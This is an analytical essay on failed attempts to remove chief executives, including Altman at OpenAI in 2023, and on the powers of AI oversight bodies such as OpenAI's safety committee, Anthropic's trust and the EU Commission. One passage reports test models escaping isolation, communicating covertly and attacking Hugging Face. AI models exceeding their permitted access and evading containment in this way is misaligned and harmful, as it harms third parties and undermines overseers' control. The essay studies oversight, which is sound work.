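Releasing the memo would have exposed Murati as its main source and published accusations that nobody had checked. Both problems came from how the directors had gathered their evidence. If an outside law firm had interviewed witnesses before the vote, the directors would have had something to show Microsoft by Friday evening, but Altman would have been more likely to find out and stop them. They had good reason to keep quiet before the vote, but gained much less from silence afterward, when Altman knew everything except the details.

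Sutskever said that the process "was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". He had been thinking about removing Altman for a year, but he had spent that year waiting for enough votes on the board and seems to have given little thought to anyone outside it.

The directors also needed a successor who would stand by the decision. They chose Mira Murati, the executive whose complaints had done the most to persuade them, which must have seemed safe. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Murati told the directors she would not serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling staff about her own role. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would win and didn't realize that her own support could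 decide the outcome.

But Murati's complaints had been about management, and she had put some of them to Altman in writing in 2022. She testified that he said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, but that she still wanted him to remain chief executive and feared the company was "completely blowing up", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The directors appear to have taken her complaints as a commitment to support his dismissal. They could have found out whether they had a successor by asking her before the vote if she would defend the dismissal in front of the staff.

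Her conduct also suggests that reasons alone would not have been enough. She was the first to sign the letter, even though she knew the directors' case about as well as anyone. In one of the 78 text messages she and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons".

Other candidates to lead OpenAI came too late. Sutskever recalls that on the Saturday or Sunday the board discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He did not know which company had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Shear had no history with the staff and no time to build support. When Altman returned, he thanked Shear, in a message to employees that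 OpenAI published, for a "key and constructive role" in reaching that outcome.

Money was a more basic weakness. OpenAI needed enormous computing power, and Microsoft supplied much of it. "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," Sutskever told the jury in 2026. Microsoft depended less on OpenAI's survival. Nadella testified that the technology would not have disappeared if OpenAI had collapsed, and that Microsoft would still have had a stake in it. He offered Altman and Brockman jobs partly to stop them from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk's xAI.

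His offer reduced what the directors could gain by holding out. In the earlier example, removal was worth 100 to the overseer and the success threshold was 40 per cent. If Altman could do the same work at Microsoft, with most of the same colleagues and no charity overseeing him, keeping him out of OpenAI might be worth only 25. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold would rise to 80 per cent.

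This also best explains a remark that did the directors great harm. In a meeting during the crisis, executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Staff quoted the remark in their letter as evidence that the board was unfit. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he was sure that OpenAI was not in them.

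Toner's answer had some logic as a bargaining position, because staff cannot easily coerce a board that would rather see the company fail than leave it in the wrong hands. But the position only makes sense if the dangerous work stops when the company fails. Once Microsoft had offered to employ everyone, a collapse would have moved the work beyond the charity's reach. If the charity had had its own money to cover a year's running costs, or a contract that guaranteed its computing power through a change of chief executive, the directors could have waited to see how many people left.

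The board might have been surprised by the employees' reaction. Sutskever had not expected them "to feel strongly either way". He was badly wrong, but the 738 signatures on their letter overstate how many were devoted to Altman. Employees would soon be able to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The company's collapse would have ended the deal, so they had a financial reason to want Altman back whatever he had done. The deal went ahead after he returned.

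Others had reasons of principle. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had backed Altman's return only because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. As in a coup, the growing list of names probably drew in people who wanted to be on the winning side. Signing carried little risk because Microsoft had promised them all jobs. By Altman's account, OpenAI did not lose a single employee, so nobody found out how many would have resigned if the directors had held out for another week.

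### The WilmerHale review

One condition of Altman's return was an independent review of what had happened, which the new board assigned to the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which did not fully support either side.

WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, had acted within its broad discretion and had accurately described its reasons in its public statement. The directors had believed that dismissing him would ease management problems and had not anticipated that it would destabilise the company. WilmerHale criticised them for acting too quickly, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".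 A board can be entitled to dismiss someone without being obliged to, so this finding does not show that the board lacked grounds to dismiss him.

The review also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. This can be reconciled with the testimony about the safety board if the directors worried that they could not rely on what Altman told them, about safety or anything else, rather than that a particular product was dangerous. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he said. She also thought that the stakes for safety were about to get much higher.

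OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted that OpenAI published only the summary of WilmerHale's review, so outsiders cannot check the firm's reasoning. The two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board as part of the deal that reinstated Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence, but that he had been too far removed to judge the investigation itself. Zilis testified that she was most troubled by the failure to tell the public what had really happened. She works for Musk and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but publishing the full report would have addressed her concern.

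### Whether Altman came out stronger

Fortune (2024) wrote that Altman had "returned empowered by a new board". The board's membership supports this less clearly than one might expect:

| | Before the dismissal | On Altman's return | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo | Taylor, Summers, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo, Altman |
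| OpenAI executives among them | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 7 |
| Directors who signed the dismissal | 4 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 7 |

Altman returned without a board seat and regained one in March 2024, more than three months later, but Brockman did not regain his then. The staff had demanded that every director resign, but D'Angelo stayed. The new board had fewer executives than the old one, and by that measure it was more independent.

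But formally independent directors may still be unwilling to vote against Altman. Anyone who joined this board knew what had happened to the last directors who dismissed him. Taylor, the new chair, had close ties to Altman and was one of two people the staff letter had proposed by name. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo used texts among Altman, Nadella and Taylor from the weekend after the dismissal to question whether the charity's board could really appoint and fire executives, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. OpenAI maintains that it can, and an incoming chair would have had to talk to Altman and Nadella in any case. Musk went further in his lawsuit and alleged that Altman had handpicked compliant directors, but this is one party's accusation.

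Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. The new directors tightened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. These changes improved oversight in ways the old board had not managed, by making it easier for directors to learn about misconduct. But the old directors had lost because they could not enforce their decision to dismiss Altman.

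Campbell worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In 2024 several of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers left. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team together, both resigned in May, and Leike publicly complained that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI disbanded the team, which had worked on keeping highly capable AI under human control. Within weeks Altman announced that he would lead a new safety committee (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science who had joined the board in August, became its chair. At the end of 2024 Campbell learned that her own team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, would also be dissolved, and she left.

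There is little evidence that this was a purge. Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. Campbell had seen OpenAI shift from research towards commercial products over the years she worked there, so the trend had causes beyond the events of that one week. The failed dismissal may have sped up the trend, because it removed the directors worried researchers would most naturally have turned to. Estimating what would have happened without the attempt is even harder here than for coups, because OpenAI is a single case.

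The attempt also does not seem to have changed how Altman managed people. Murati testified that after his return he still delayed or avoided controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear. She left in 2024 and founded her own company. If she is right, he had learned that he could survive a dismissal without correcting the behaviour that led to it. Some of his apparent new strength predated the dismissal, though. Microsoft and the staff had needed Altman before November 2023, and the directors learned how much only after they dismissed him.

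### What the 2026 trial exposed

Altman was still chief executive when the trial opened, and OpenAI was worth $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. By those measures he had won completely, but his reputation fared less well. The Standard reported that Molo confronted him with comments from eight people, including Musk, who said he had misled or lied to others. When a lawyer asked Murati whether she had thought Altman was honest in autumn 2023, she paused for a long time, then answered, "Not always." Documents showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI.

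Altman said that he generally recused himself where his interests might conflict, and Taylor testified that he had been forthright about them. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the vast majority of employees had asked for him back. That is true, but it shows only that they wanted him as chief executive, which Murati also wanted.

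Much of this evidence would probably have stayed private if the board had never acted. A magistrate judge ruled that Altman's termination was relevant to Musk's lawsuit, which let lawyers question the people who had witnessed it. In 2025 and 2026, the public learned what the directors had failed to explain in 2023. By then, three of the directors had long been off the board, and the employees who had asked for written evidence had already made their choice.

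Musk's lawsuit asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's board, among other remedies. This attempt failed on 18 May 2026. The nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

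The verdict does not settle whether Altman misled his directors or whether they were right to remove him, because the jurors did not have to decide either question.

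## Other chief executives who returned or refused to go

Executives have also regained their posts, or refused to leave them, at companies more ordinary than OpenAI, which had no shareholders and whose unusual structure might explain its board's defeat. The most instructive case is that of Arthur T. Demoulas, who ran the New England supermarket chain Market Basket, because boards dismissed him twice, eleven years apart, and only the second dismissal held.

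### Market Basket in 2014

Two branches of the Demoulas family owned the chain. Demoulas became chief executive in 2008, and although his cousins' branch held 50.5 per cent of the shares, one of its members voted with him, which gave him control of the board. She changed sides in 2013, according to *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015). The new majority restricted his powers that summer and dismissed him on 23 June 2014. Demoulas had once told the directors, "There's only one boss in the company." According to *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), a Delaware court opinion on his later dismissal, the board said in 2014 that it dismissed him because he had failed to provide information to the directors or to meet them when asked.

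Market Basket's directors had a year's warning of how their staff would react, whereas OpenAI's directors did not foresee their staff's reaction. In 2013 nearly every Market Basket store director wrote to the board that firing Demoulas would seriously damage the company, and more than a thousand of his supporters gathered outside a board meeting. The board still fired him, put two outsiders in charge, and fired two executives with about 100 years of service between them. Other senior managers resigned.

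On 18 July most of the 200 head-office staff, 300 warehouse workers and 65 truck drivers walked out. Store employees urged customers to shop elsewhere, and in less than two weeks sales had fallen by more than 90 per cent. The new chief executives set deadlines for returning to work, which the strikers ignored, and held a job fair that few people attended. The strikers had no union and, as Ton and colleagues point out, no legal protection. Many went six weeks without pay. Their strike is much stronger evidence of loyalty than the letter from OpenAI's staff, who gave up little by signing it.

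The dispute ended on 27 August, when the cousins agreed to sell their shares to Demoulas's side of the family for $1.6 billion. He returned at once with full authority over operations. The two outsiders stayed on to monitor him and report to the board until the sale closed in December.

The cousins lost control of the company, but the failed dismissal led to a sale that some of them had wanted four years earlier. Those cousins had tried to sell their shares to the company in 2010, and the board had refused to buy.

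### Why the second dismissal held

For several years Demoulas was clearly stronger. Four of the five directors on the new board had served before the split, and he later testified that he could not think of anything he wanted that they had voted against. His personal lawyer became the company secretary. But in the deal that restored him, he and his three sisters had bought out their cousins. He ended up with 28.4 per cent of the shares and each sister with 20.4 per cent, so the sisters together had a majority and could remove him.

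The sisters used it slowly, putting three outside directors on the five-member board between 2019 and 2023, one at a time and over his objections. The owners gained control in small steps, much as the ruler does in Svolik's model.

In August 2024 the new directors gave Demoulas a written list of five requests. They asked for budgets, a say over building projects above $10 million, and presentations from other senior managers. They also asked him not to celebrate the 2014 walkout and to accept that his children would not succeed him. He made no real progress on any of the requests. At a meeting in January 2025 he pounded the table and asked each director in turn whether they would fire him.

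The directors then began to prepare. One sounded out a possible interim chief executive, and two asked a recently retired manager whether staff would walk out again, which he doubted. In April they heard from two sources that Demoulas's lieutenants were pressing employees to choose sides in case anything happened to him. They learned that he had approved $15 million in bonuses to thank staff for 2014 without telling the board. If he was organising resistance, their chances of removing him would only get worse. OpenAI's directors may have thought the same about their own majority.

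In May 2025 the three directors formed a committee that left out a colleague they expected to warn Demoulas. They hired lawyers and three public relations firms, then suspended him on full pay along with his main lieutenants and his children. His spokesperson's firm set up a website that published the directors' contact details, and some of them received death threats. Its social media account promoted a newspaper article calling for a boycott. Two of the suspended lieutenants visited more than 25 company sites to rally support, but the stores kept trading. On 9 September, after mediation failed, the board dismissed Demoulas and made the finance chief interim chief executive.

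The directors had asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to confirm that the dismissal was valid, and on 20 April 2026 it did. Laster found that they had acted in good faith, and noted that the company had performed well since. He applied the business judgment rule, under which courts do not second-guess the decisions of independent directors unless a challenger proves bad faith or carelessness. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) notes that, under the ruling, a board must not deceive a chief executive who is also a director, but does not owe him enough warning to let him block his own removal. It was therefore lawful for the directors to keep their plan secret before the vote, as OpenAI's directors also did.

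The ruling does not establish that a second walkout was coming. One director admitted he had no way to judge the reports about it and had not tried to verify them. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated and concluded that Demoulas had condoned, and more likely orchestrated, such a plan. But the firm was also advising the directors in their dispute with him and later represented them in court. Demoulas did not contest the firm's conclusions, which gives them some weight.

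Both boards started by restricting his powers, and the first waited almost a year before dismissing him, so patience seems unlikely to explain the second board's success. Other differences look more important. In 2025 the people most able to organise a walkout were already suspended when the news broke, and the executives who took over already worked there. In 2014 many employees had feared that the cousins would sell the chain, raise prices and cut benefits, but the owners in 2025 were his sisters, who had generally shared his preference for growth over large payouts. All these differences favoured the second board, so comparing only these two events cannot show which mattered most.

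The failed attempt to remove Demoulas in 2014 gave him reason to think he could survive a dismissal, and the next directors learned from it what they had to plan for. A failed attempt reveals how strong an incumbent is, and it can also reveal how he wins, which helps anyone who tries again.

### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned in November 2026. The board did not dismiss him. He had faced reports about his personal life, including a relationship with a technology executive whom US officials reportedly suspected of being a Chinese spy. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (Martin, 2026) reports that the board announced an investigation on 8 November. The board accepted his resignation three days later, according to *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns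 as President, CEO and Board Member* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Nvidia announced on 12 November that its finance chief, Colette Kress, would be interim chief executive while it searched for a permanent one, but it gave no reason for the change. It also appointed Harvey Jones as the first chair in its history. The directors may have asked Huang to go, but they have not said so, and his case counts as a failed removal attempt only if they did.

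The share price fell by 12 to 14 per cent when trading opened that day but was down only about 4 per cent by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). This was far less severe than the collapse in sales that made Market Basket's owners settle. On 17 November the board still ruled out Huang's return, according to Stanciuc's *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (2026). Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the board "does not intend" to bring him back.

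*Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump wrote on Sunday 22 November that Huang's reinstatement would be the best thing for the company and the country. The next morning the board voted unanimously to reinstate him as chief executive and director. Nvidia said that the directors had held a series of meetings with Huang and were satisfied with his candour. It added that information from senior US officials had left them confident he posed no risk to national security.

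Those meetings suggest that the board was already reconsidering before Trump's post, so his public appeal may not have changed its decision. But the government was not a neutral adviser, since it controls which chips Nvidia may export and was investigating the company at the time. The board would have found it hard to ignore the president's wishes even if he made no threat.

Huang was under more supervision when he returned than before he left. Jones remained chair, and the independent directors continued their investigation. The board had also recently formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and security risks, and it was looking for a chief compliance officer who would report to a board committee. Trump himself said that the company should keep investigating its compliance with export controls. Nvidia seems to have added more oversight in two weeks than many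 boards do in years, perhaps because the scandal made it easy to justify and because Huang was absent.

On 3 December Huang testified before the US Senate. PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he apologised for falling short of the company's standards and said he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia had complied with export controls. It also reports that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, and that senators intended to keep investigating. Ten days after his return, it was too early to know whether the new committee would ever overrule him.

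### A shareholder vote at LIXIL

Shareholders reversed the removal of Kinya Seto, chief executive of the Japanese building-products company LIXIL. In October 2018 LIXIL announced that he would step down, and Yoichiro Ushioda, from a founding family that held only about 3 per cent of the shares, took over. It later emerged that Seto had agreed to go because he thought the board's nominating committee wanted him out, while the committee believed he wanted to leave.

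Several large fund managers objected, more because they distrusted how Seto had lost his job than out of loyalty to him. They demanded a special meeting to remove Ushioda, who left the board in May 2019. At the annual meeting on 25 June, Seto and his allies put up eight candidates for the board against the company's list. All eight won, which gave them a majority of the 14 seats, and the new board made Seto chief executive again that day.

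The fund managers won because the law let them replace the directors. They had no stores to close or jobs to quit. Six people from the company's list also won seats, so Seto returned to a board on which a sizeable minority did not owe him their seats.

The LIXIL case also shows that reinstating a chief executive can be good for oversight. If the nominating committee acted on a false impression, the shareholders were correcting a mistake, and it would be wrong to count the reinstatement as a defeat for oversight.

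### A company seal at Arm China

Allen Wu ran Arm China, a joint venture in which the British chip designer Arm held a minority stake and Chinese investors held the majority. In June 2020 the board voted seven to one to remove him, alleging that he had failed to disclose conflicts of interest involving an investment fund he had set up. Both groups of owners supported the decision, but Wu rejected it and kept running the company.

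He could do so because he was Arm China's registered legal representative and held its seal, a stamp that authenticates contracts and official filings in China. The board needed to register a new representative with the local authorities, but the filing normally requires the seal. Some employees published letters supporting him. The board succeeded only in late April 2022, when officials in Shenzhen accepted the change of representative and two new co-chief executives took over.

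Wu's opponents had the votes and the owners' backing, but for nearly two years they could not get anyone to act on their decision. Wu could stay in his post without being popular or hard to replace. By the definition used here, the attempt was a failure for most of that time, though it eventually succeeded.

### How common reversals are

No dataset of reversed dismissals seems to exist. None of the cases described here could appear in Gentry and colleagues' database, which covers only large listed American companies and stops in 2018. OpenAI and Market Basket had no listed shares, LIXIL's main listing is in Tokyo, Arm China is a joint venture, and Huang resigned eight years after the database ends.

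Most research on dismissals is about why they happen, not whether they last. In 1994 the sociologist William Ocasio set out two opposing views. In the first, a chief executive becomes harder to remove over time because he fills the company with allies. In the second, his ideas go out of date and rivals emerge to challenge him. Ocasio's evidence from large American industrial companies between 1960 and 1990 favoured the second view, especially when a company was performing badly. Demoulas's career has elements of both, since his control grew for five years after 2014 and then weakened as his sisters changed the board, although the company was doing well throughout.

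In 2002 Wei Shen and Albert Cannella studied dismissals in which the next chief executive came from inside the company. They treated senior executives as possible challengers with their own interest in the top job, which helps explain why OpenAI's directors found allies in Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. But a study limited to who lost the job and who got it would not explain why Murati held it for only a few days.

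Christopher Bingham and colleagues reported in 2020 that companies led by "boomerang" chief executives, who return to a company they once led, did worse on the stock market than companies with new leaders. But most of these executives had been away for years, and many had left on good terms, so the finding is weak evidence about someone who returns within a fortnight of being forced out.

Without a full list of dismissals, people rely on the cases they remember, which are a biased sample. Suppose boards dismiss 1,000 chief executives and reverse ten of the dismissals. If the press heavily covers nine of the reversals but only 20 of the 990 dismissals that last, a newspaper reader will conclude that nearly a third of dismissals fail, when the true figure is 1 per cent.

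Most dismissals are permanent, including some that met resistance. After investors forced Travis Kalanick out as chief executive of Uber in 2017, more than a thousand employees signed a petition for his return, but he did not get the job back.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who held the votes | Reason given | Who supported the executive | Outcome | Constraints afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
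| OpenAI, 2023 | Four of six directors | Lack of candour with the board | Nearly all staff, Microsoft | Returned in five days | Outside review, mostly new directors |
| Nvidia, 2026 (resignation) | The directors | None | President Trump | Returned in 11 days | Board chair, investigation, security committee |
| Market Basket, 2014 | Cousins with 50.5% of shares | Withholding information, avoiding the board | Staff, customers, suppliers | Returned in nine weeks | Monitors until the sale closed, $1.6 billion of debt, sisters' majority |
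| Market Basket, 2025 | Three outside directors, backed by the sisters | Resisting oversight, suspected walkout plan | Lieutenants, some customers | Dismissed 15 weeks after suspension | Not applicable |
| LIXIL, 2018–19 | The board, then shareholders | None that both sides accepted | Fund managers | Returned in eight months | Six directors from the rival list |
| Arm China, 2020–22 | Seven of eight directors | Undisclosed conflicts of interest | Some staff | Stayed for almost two years | None the board could enforce until it replaced him |

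A board majority was not enough in 2014 or 2023, or at Arm China until the authorities stepped in. In each case the directors had made a valid decision but depended on truck drivers, engineers or a registration office to make it effective. The second Market Basket board had thought about this in advance. Its example does not show that preparation guarantees success, because boards that prepared well and still lost may have kept quiet about it.

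A leader who returns can still be restrained. In the table, Huang, Seto and Demoulas all came back to people who could still remove them, and Demoulas's sisters eventually did. Constraints can also be strong after a quick return, as Huang was away for only 11 days and came back to some of the most extensive. But his directors had changed their own minds and had not been forced out, whereas at OpenAI mostly new directors were responsible for enforcing whatever constraints followed.

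## What AI oversight bodies can do, and who can undo it

Like the boards of Market Basket and OpenAI, the bodies that oversee AI companies in late 2026 need other people to carry out their decisions. Some also depend on people who can cancel their orders or rewrite their powers. A charity controls OpenAI, a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and public authorities in Europe and the United States have some power over both companies. Most of these powers are recent, and no oversight body is known to have used the strongest ones, such as forcing a company to withdraw a model from sale.

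### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest.

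The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object to the change in return for 20 concessions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out most of the Foundation's current powers. The Foundation's special class of shares gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them without cause. "Sole" applies only to appointment, so someone else may also be able to remove directors. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or create new shares that vote on directors.

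The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over models. It reviews how OpenAI develops and releases them, and it can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who had criticised the restructuring, reports his testimony in an audit of OpenAI's commitments. Kolter also said the company had not pushed back. This is encouraging, but we don't know what would happen if OpenAI refused to delay a model it badly wanted to release.

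In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 AI agents, meaning models that work on tasks on their own, had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Around 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the attack, the company took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

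A power to halt releases could not have prevented the attack, which happened during testing. The committee also oversees development, so it could presumably have suspended the tests if it had known about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about them. The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own. The company must provide the Foundation with reasonable staff and resources for free, and the Foundation's board has the final word on what is reasonable, so if the committee is understaffed, the Foundation may not have asked for enough. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation at the trial as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

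The Foundation's other directors are best placed to undo the committee's work. They gave the committee its authority by a resolution in September 2024 and could presumably change that authority by another. They would have to notify California's attorney general in advance but would not need his consent, and the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. In September 2026 every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. If the committee halted a release, people who also direct the company could therefore soon vote to take away its power to do so. They would be taking a legal risk, because they owe their duties to the charity's mission, and removing the committee's power during a dispute would look like a breach.

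OpenAI promised some protection against this. Under the commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must stay off the company's board from October 2026. By September OpenAI had not named the second of these directors, but it had added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. One more independent director would not change the outcome of a vote, but would make it harder for the other Foundation directors to act without anyone outside the company's board noticing.

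California's attorney general has a stronger position on changes of ownership. The Foundation must give him 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The 21 days start only when he has all the material facts. He can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. He has no veto, but three weeks should be long enough to ask a judge for a temporary order. A San Francisco court hears any dispute, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without his consent.

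Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal but still contrary to the charity's mission. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the committee needed more independence, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*.

Others think independent guardians are the problem. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave an independent board in charge of the company's social mission. After Ben & Jerry's announced in 2021 that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund investments in Unilever. Jesse Fried, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the guardians could do whatever they wanted, however much it hurt Unilever,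 and "couldn't easily be removed". He had assumed that nobody would copy the arrangement, but OpenAI later did.

But Unilever got its way without removing them by selling the Israeli business in 2022 to a local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream. Guardians with secure seats can still lose if the incumbent can sell or move what they are guarding. In 2023, Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff threatened to move it in this way. The Foundation's veto over major asset sales lets it block a sale like Unilever's, but doesn't stop staff from leaving.

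### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its overseers, the up to five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, have no financial stake in it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law allows directors of such a corporation to balance profit against the public interest, but that nobody outside the company can hold them to account for how they do it. The Trust is supposed to fill that gap by choosing directors.

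Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped to design the Trust, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that a special class of shares entitled the trustees to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for information and resources, though it may refuse if a request would expose customers' secrets or cost far more than it is worth. They also receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

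The Trust can generally elect and remove its directors without a triggering event, but it cannot order Anthropic to do anything. According to the company's prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a model, the trustees would have to persuade their directors to act or replace them with people who would. Those directors would then have to instruct managers who might resist. OpenAI's directors lost in 2023 even though they could dismiss the chief executive themselves, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do.

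The Trust has used its power to elect directors several times. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. By October they had lost that majority, because one of the four seats the Trust was entitled to fill on the seven-member board was empty (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat. They are not publicly known to have removed a director or tried to overrule management.

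Shareholders can also undo the Trust itself. Under the 2023 design, a large enough majority of them could change its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects shareholders against the trustees, so it answers Fried's complaint about guardians whom nobody can remove. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues, by contrast, that the Trust may be worth little if shareholders can abolish it, because it exists to act against people with enormous sums at stake.

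*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* offers a more favourable reading, based on the company's charter. It argues that, under the version it examines, the Trust's special shares last until the Trust decides to convert them, and that Anthropic cannot take away their powers before then. Critics and defenders can both be right, because the failsafe is probably in the unpublished agreement that created the Trust. The charter would then protect the trustees from the company, but not from a supermajority of shareholders using the agreement.

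The people who could form that supermajority changed when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that it became a listed company on 19 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single new share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. Employees hold another special class of shares that votes on a few limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

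If the founders' votes count towards the supermajority, outside investors cannot reach it without them, because everyone else combined has only 49.9 per cent. This makes the Trust safer from investors who want faster profits but less safe from the managers it is supposed to oversee, who need only the employees' agreement. The kind of alliance that defeated OpenAI's directors therefore seems to have a formal vote at Anthropic. The founders may never want to use it. In the filing, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A company that wanted a powerless Trust could also have avoided creating one, but an overseer is needed most when the founders are wrong.

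The Trust's influence may grow as founders leave. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough of them have left, though he regards it as a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both appointed by the Trust. The prospectus's cover pages promise trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields. That expertise may help them choose good directors, but they will depend on those directors to tell them about a dangerous model in time.

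### The European Commission

Companies cannot revoke the powers of the public regulators that oversee them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the most extensive powers over models. Under the EU's AI Act (2024), it oversees general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Makers of the most capable ones must also test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these extra duties since 2 August 2026.

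It would normally start by demanding documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a risk on a European scale, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must give them access. It can then tell the company to reduce the risk or, where necessary, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses at any stage, or that breaks its duties deliberately or carelessly, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. At that rate over a full year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

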